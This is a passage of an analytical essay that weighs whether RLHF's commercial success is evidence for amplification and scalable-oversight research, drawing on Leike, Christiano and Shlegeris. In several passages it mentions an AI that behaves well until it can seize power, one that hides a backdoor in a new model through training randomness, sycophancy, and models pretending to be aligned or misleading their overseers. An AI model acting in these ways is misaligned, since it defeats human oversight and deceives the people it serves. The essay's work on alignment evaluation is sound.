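This depends on measuring the gain by subtraction. Hawthorne and Fitelson also consider dividing the new probability by the old one, and by that measure $A$ and the whole program gain equally, since both have doubled. So a supporter who says that RLHF doubled the chance that amplification is sound and a critic who says that it provided no evidence about decomposition can both be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation describes a similar response by Theo Kuipers, who accepts that the combination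 gets some support but attributes all of it to the part that the evidence bears on.

The example also shows why further sales add almost nothing to the program's probability. They mostly repeat a test that RLHF has already passed, and because the probability of $A$ can't exceed 1, no amount of sales can raise the program's probability above 40%. If InstructGPT had raised $A$ to 98%, the program's probability would have been 39.2%. If all the chatbots sold since then had raised $A$ to 99.9%, it would now be just under 40%.

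### Results that would separate the theories

Evidence favours one theory over another only if they lead to different predictions. Four views about training on human judgment lead to these:

| View | Tasks people can judge | Tasks people can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback costs too much | RLHF fails | RLHF fails |
| Plain RLHF is enough | RLHF works | RLHF works |
| Amplification is necessary and sufficient | RLHF works | RLHF fails, amplification works |
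| The whole approach is a dead end | RLHF works | Both fail |

The success of ChatGPT contradicted only the first view. The other three all predict a good chatbot for everyday tasks, so ChatGPT's success doesn't help anyone choose between them.

The encyclopedia's entry on confirmation describes a stricter standard called eliminativism, under which a result supports a hypothesis only if the result would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. By this standard, RLHF's early results support the cheap-feedback assumption. Leike, who helped produce them, writes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that when he started, he thought it reasonably likely that RLHF wouldn't really work. He was thinking of generative adversarial networks, an earlier method of generating images, which took many researchers several years to train reliably. RLHF's success doesn't support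 amplification as a whole by the same standard, because plain RLHF would have produced good chatbots even if amplification could never work.

Inferring that a plan is sound because it led to a successful product also risks the base-rate fallacy, which here means ignoring how common sound plans were to begin with. Suppose that five of 100 ambitious plans for making advanced AI safe are sound, and that all five lead to a successful product along the way, as do 19 of the 95 unsound plans. Then only five of the 24 plans with a successful product, or about 21%, are sound. Nobody knows the real figures, so it is better to examine the evidence for each assumption separately.

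### What customers can judge

Sales show that people like a product enough to pay for it. Leike's essay helps explain when they are also a good sign of quality. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building one, and buyers can read reviews, so bad phones tend to sell poorly. But checking a nutritional supplement takes expensive lab equipment, and many supplements sell despite containing less of the active ingredient than their labels claim.

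Users can judge some of a chatbot's answers more easily than others. Someone who asks for a polite email to a landlord can read it and tell whether it will do, but a user who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may not be able to tell whether the answer is right, and may never find out if nothing goes visibly wrong. InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted writing and brainstorming, which they could judge fairly well.

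Sales are also a poor check on the ratings used in RLHF. *Scientific Realism* explains that evidence is stronger when it comes from independent methods, as when biologists see the same dense bodies in blood platelets with a light microscope and an electron microscope. Raters and customers are less independent than that. Both tend to reward an answer that sounds right, so a model that has learned to please one group will probably please the other, whether or not its answers are true. For example, users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

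Some customers learn more with time. A company that uses a chatbot to write software will notice if the software keeps crashing, so its decision to renew a subscription reflects results that a rater might not have foreseen. Renewals are therefore better evidence about hard tasks than a thumbs-up, though they don't reflect undetected failures, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. Models' success at programming is also now partly due to automatically checked rewards, not just RLHF.

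Other failures might not show up in any customer's experience. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, discusses such failures in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022). If a model's strategy is to behave well until it has a chance to seize power, even an overseer who judges every action correctly will give it good feedback, and its customers would be just as satisfied.

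In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano argued that people's views on alignment shouldn't depend too closely on how they feel about the way companies make their models behave. He worried that if companies held up extremely cautious, inoffensive chatbots as successes of alignment, people who found them annoying would turn against the whole idea. Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, shared this worry but resisted separating alignment so sharply from its near-term applications. On Christiano's view, how well a chatbot sells neither confirms nor refutes alignment research.

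### If amplification worked, would companies use it?

If amplification worked, AI companies would presumably be using it, since they have plenty of money and talented staff. That they aren't may therefore be evidence against the theory, but how strong depends on how likely they would be to use amplification if the theory were true.

One reason it might be fairly likely is that demand was low. Most customers could judge most of what they asked for, and no company would pay for a team of helpers to check something as simple as a birthday poem. The methods also weren't ready. In his talk on supervising AI on hard tasks, Leike said that proposals for scalable oversight were still "kind of ideas", and that nobody knew how well they worked or what it would take to make them work.

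Companies also had cheaper substitutes. They could train labellers better, use AI graders, choose tasks a program can check, or supervise a model on easy tasks and hope that what it learned carried over to hard ones. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike called the most extreme version of this last approach the "RLHF YOLO story", in which a developer collects a lot of ordinary feedback and hopes for the best. In his 2022 essay he compared relying mainly on such generalisation to flying blind, because a developer who isn't evaluating the model's work can't tell when the generalisation stops. Companies could therefore keep using a substitute for a long time without noticing that it fails.

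Finally, the most important use might not be a product. Leike wanted an AI that could do alignment research, with people and AI assistants checking its work. Since OpenAI wouldn't be selling this system, he thought it wouldn't matter much if it were less efficient than its rivals. A method could therefore be valuable to a company even if none of its products used it. This defence works better for recursive reward modelling than for Christiano's original theory, which was supposed to produce competitive systems.

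The earlier example can be extended to put rough numbers on this. Suppose that if $B$ is true, there is still an 80% chance that no company would have adopted amplification yet, and that if $B$ is false, none would have. After seeing that no company has adopted it, the probability of $B$ is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 0.35$$

It has fallen only slightly, from 40% to 35%. If the excuses were weaker and the 80% were only 30%, it would fall to 17%. The absence of amplification should therefore count for more as the excuses run out. Some ran out a while ago, when models passed the size that Christiano thought decomposition needed. But the excuse that cheaper substitutes exist is stronger than it was in 2020, because developers can now train on many automatically checked tasks.

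If a company did try amplification and it failed, the result would still be hard to interpret. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that a scientific hypothesis makes testable predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose an amplified system produced a bad transit plan. The person might have asked poor subquestions, the copies might have shared a mistake, distillation might have lost something, or the task might not split up. A supporter could always blame one of the first three and keep the decomposition assumption.

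Adjusting other assumptions can make a theory fit the facts without giving it any support. The encyclopedia's entry on confirmation gives the example of the dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles. Wave theorists derived one observed fact after another from their theory. Particle theorists could adjust their other assumptions to fit the same facts, but it was clear that they were repairing their theory rather than confirming it. Blaming small models for amplification's slow progress is the same kind of repair, so by itself it doesn't support the theory.

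Whether companies have left amplification out of their products also depends on what counts as amplification. If recursive reward modelling counts, they have adopted a little of the theory by using AI critics to help human raters. But Leike notes in his essay that most people use the word only for the version that trains by imitation, and companies have adopted almost none of that.

### Is RLHF progress on alignment?

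In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends RLHF as groundwork and argues that researchers should solve real problems one at a time. A warning that RLHF will eventually fail in some exotic way will persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail that way. Building it also shows researchers which of their predictions are wrong, and he thought the safety community was taking some weak arguments too seriously.

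He also thought researchers needed practice at turning theories into working systems. In his view, Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work, although some are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He expected trial and error to solve most such difficulties. DeepMind's debate training supports this view a little, since a word limit was enough to stop the critic from winning just by writing more.

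Christiano's claim that later methods would use the same machinery has held up well, for instance in CriticGPT. But he also rejected any "vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'", and said that work on RLHF needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. Making a chatbot more pleasant isn't enough on its own. One example he thought would qualify is getting models to answer correctly when overseers can't easily judge the answer and there is no other feedback.

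Shlegeris thinks the dispute is confused because people are answering different questions. He describes RLHF with unaided humans, when treated as a complete plan for building very powerful AI, as the scheme of people who "didn’t really try much at all", partly because of the evaluation-limit claim. But he thinks RLHF is very likely to be useful as one part of a plan. He compares it to backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a neural network's weights), which will probably also be part of any good plan, though nobody would call it an alignment technique.

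Shlegeris does describe one way cheaper RLHF could help with harder oversight. Suppose the only judgments good enough to align a model come from highly skilled labellers, and each judgment takes an hour and costs $100. Training would cost $500,000 if it needed 5,000 judgments and $500 million if it needed 5 million. Amplified judgments would also be slow and expensive, so whether amplification is affordable could depend on having a method that learns from fewer of them. But Shlegeris didn't usually recommend working on this, partly because it might also speed up the arrival of powerful AI.

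### Winning on easy mode

Leike drew more encouragement from RLHF than the worked example supports. He was struck that InstructGPT needed only about 300,000 training episodes, few enough for people to have rated every one by hand, and that raters preferred it to a model 100 times larger. He would have been amazed if they had preferred it to a model just five times larger. He concluded that language models already contain a lot of information about what people value, and that it is surprisingly easy to get them to act on it.

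If he is right, the assumption that RLHF's success has no bearing on $B$ is too strict, because amplification needs helpers that try to help, and such models would make better helpers. Leike compares the situation to a game in which a player who can't win on easy mode shouldn't expect to win on hard mode, but may still lose on hard mode after winning on easy.

This comparison implies a small update. If success on easy tasks is certain when $B$ is true and 80% likely when it is false, then seeing that success raises the probability of $B$ from 40% to about 45%. Leike's evidence comes from the details of experiments that were complete before ChatGPT had any customers, and the later sales don't add to it.

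His hopes for hard tasks depend on the assumption behind recursive reward modelling, that evaluating work is easier than doing it. One of his new examples is NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and real committees can also agree because they share blind spots.

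Leike acknowledges that adversarial work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, an AI could hide a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also admits that checking code could be harder than writing it if the code is too dangerous to run. Customer satisfaction with chatbots is not evidence about either case.

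### Critics and defenders

Some critics think RLHF made things worse by hiding problems. They argue that it removes only the behaviour that looks bad, so companies can sell models that seem safe but aren't, and researchers may lose their best examples of what is wrong. Strong sales don't answer this objection, because models with well-hidden problems would also sell well.

Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He also thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that matter most, such as a model misleading its overseers. Without RLHF, he argues, developers would have tried many other hacks to cover up the same problems. Later research on sycophancy and misleading answers suggests he was right that RLHF makes such examples easier to produce.

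Shlegeris has a weaker answer to the worry that people will relax. He agrees that superficially aligned models will fool some researchers and policymakers, but doubts that safety researchers could have prevented this by boycotting RLHF, since even a little of it is enough to make a model look aligned. Companies also adopted RLHF without waiting for a thorough inspection of it. When Casper and colleagues announced *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, their survey of more than 250 papers, they wrote that there had been relatively little public work organising the method's problems, even though it was already the industry's default.

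Other critics say that RLHF is the first step of an approach that is impractical as a whole. Christiano accepts that this objection would be powerful if true, because most of the benefits he claims would disappear. In the example, these critics might give $B$ a 2% chance instead of 40%. Establishing $A$ would then raise the program's chance of success from 1% to 2%, which they could reasonably consider too small a gain to matter.

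Christiano thinks the critics' case has three weak points. Nearly all the difficulties they predict begin only after AI reaches human level, and nobody knows how long after. It is an open empirical question whether models will pretend to be aligned despite simple countermeasures, and he thinks existing arguments can't justify putting the probability at 90% rather than 50%. The critics may also underestimate how much RLHF can improve. These disagreements are all about future systems, and both sides expected today's chatbots to work.

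Other critics would prefer alternatives to RLHF, such as carefully choosing the prompt for a model that only predicts text. Shlegeris argues that RLHF is probably safer because it gets more out of a given model, so a developer can reach the performance they need with a less capable one. This argument works for a developer who stops at that level, but companies generally apply RLHF to their most capable model.

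People who count RLHF as a gain usually compare it with writing goals by hand. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports that researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant than the one learned from human feedback. Programmers who struggle to define a backflip have little hope of defining a good life. Leike recalls that a few years earlier, powerful AI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch to maximise simple objectives, such as winning games or surviving. Such agents wouldn't have known much about human values.

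This is a real gain, though RLHF should share the credit with pretraining, which gave language models their knowledge of people. It is also less secure than it looked in 2022. That December, Shlegeris suggested that it might be even worse than RLHF with unaided humans to train models on automated rewards, for instance from a series of mathematics problems, and hope they turn out aligned. Companies have since made automated rewards a central part of training. They still use preference training, so they haven't adopted the plan he described, but a growing share of what they train models to pursue again comes from scores that a program can compute.
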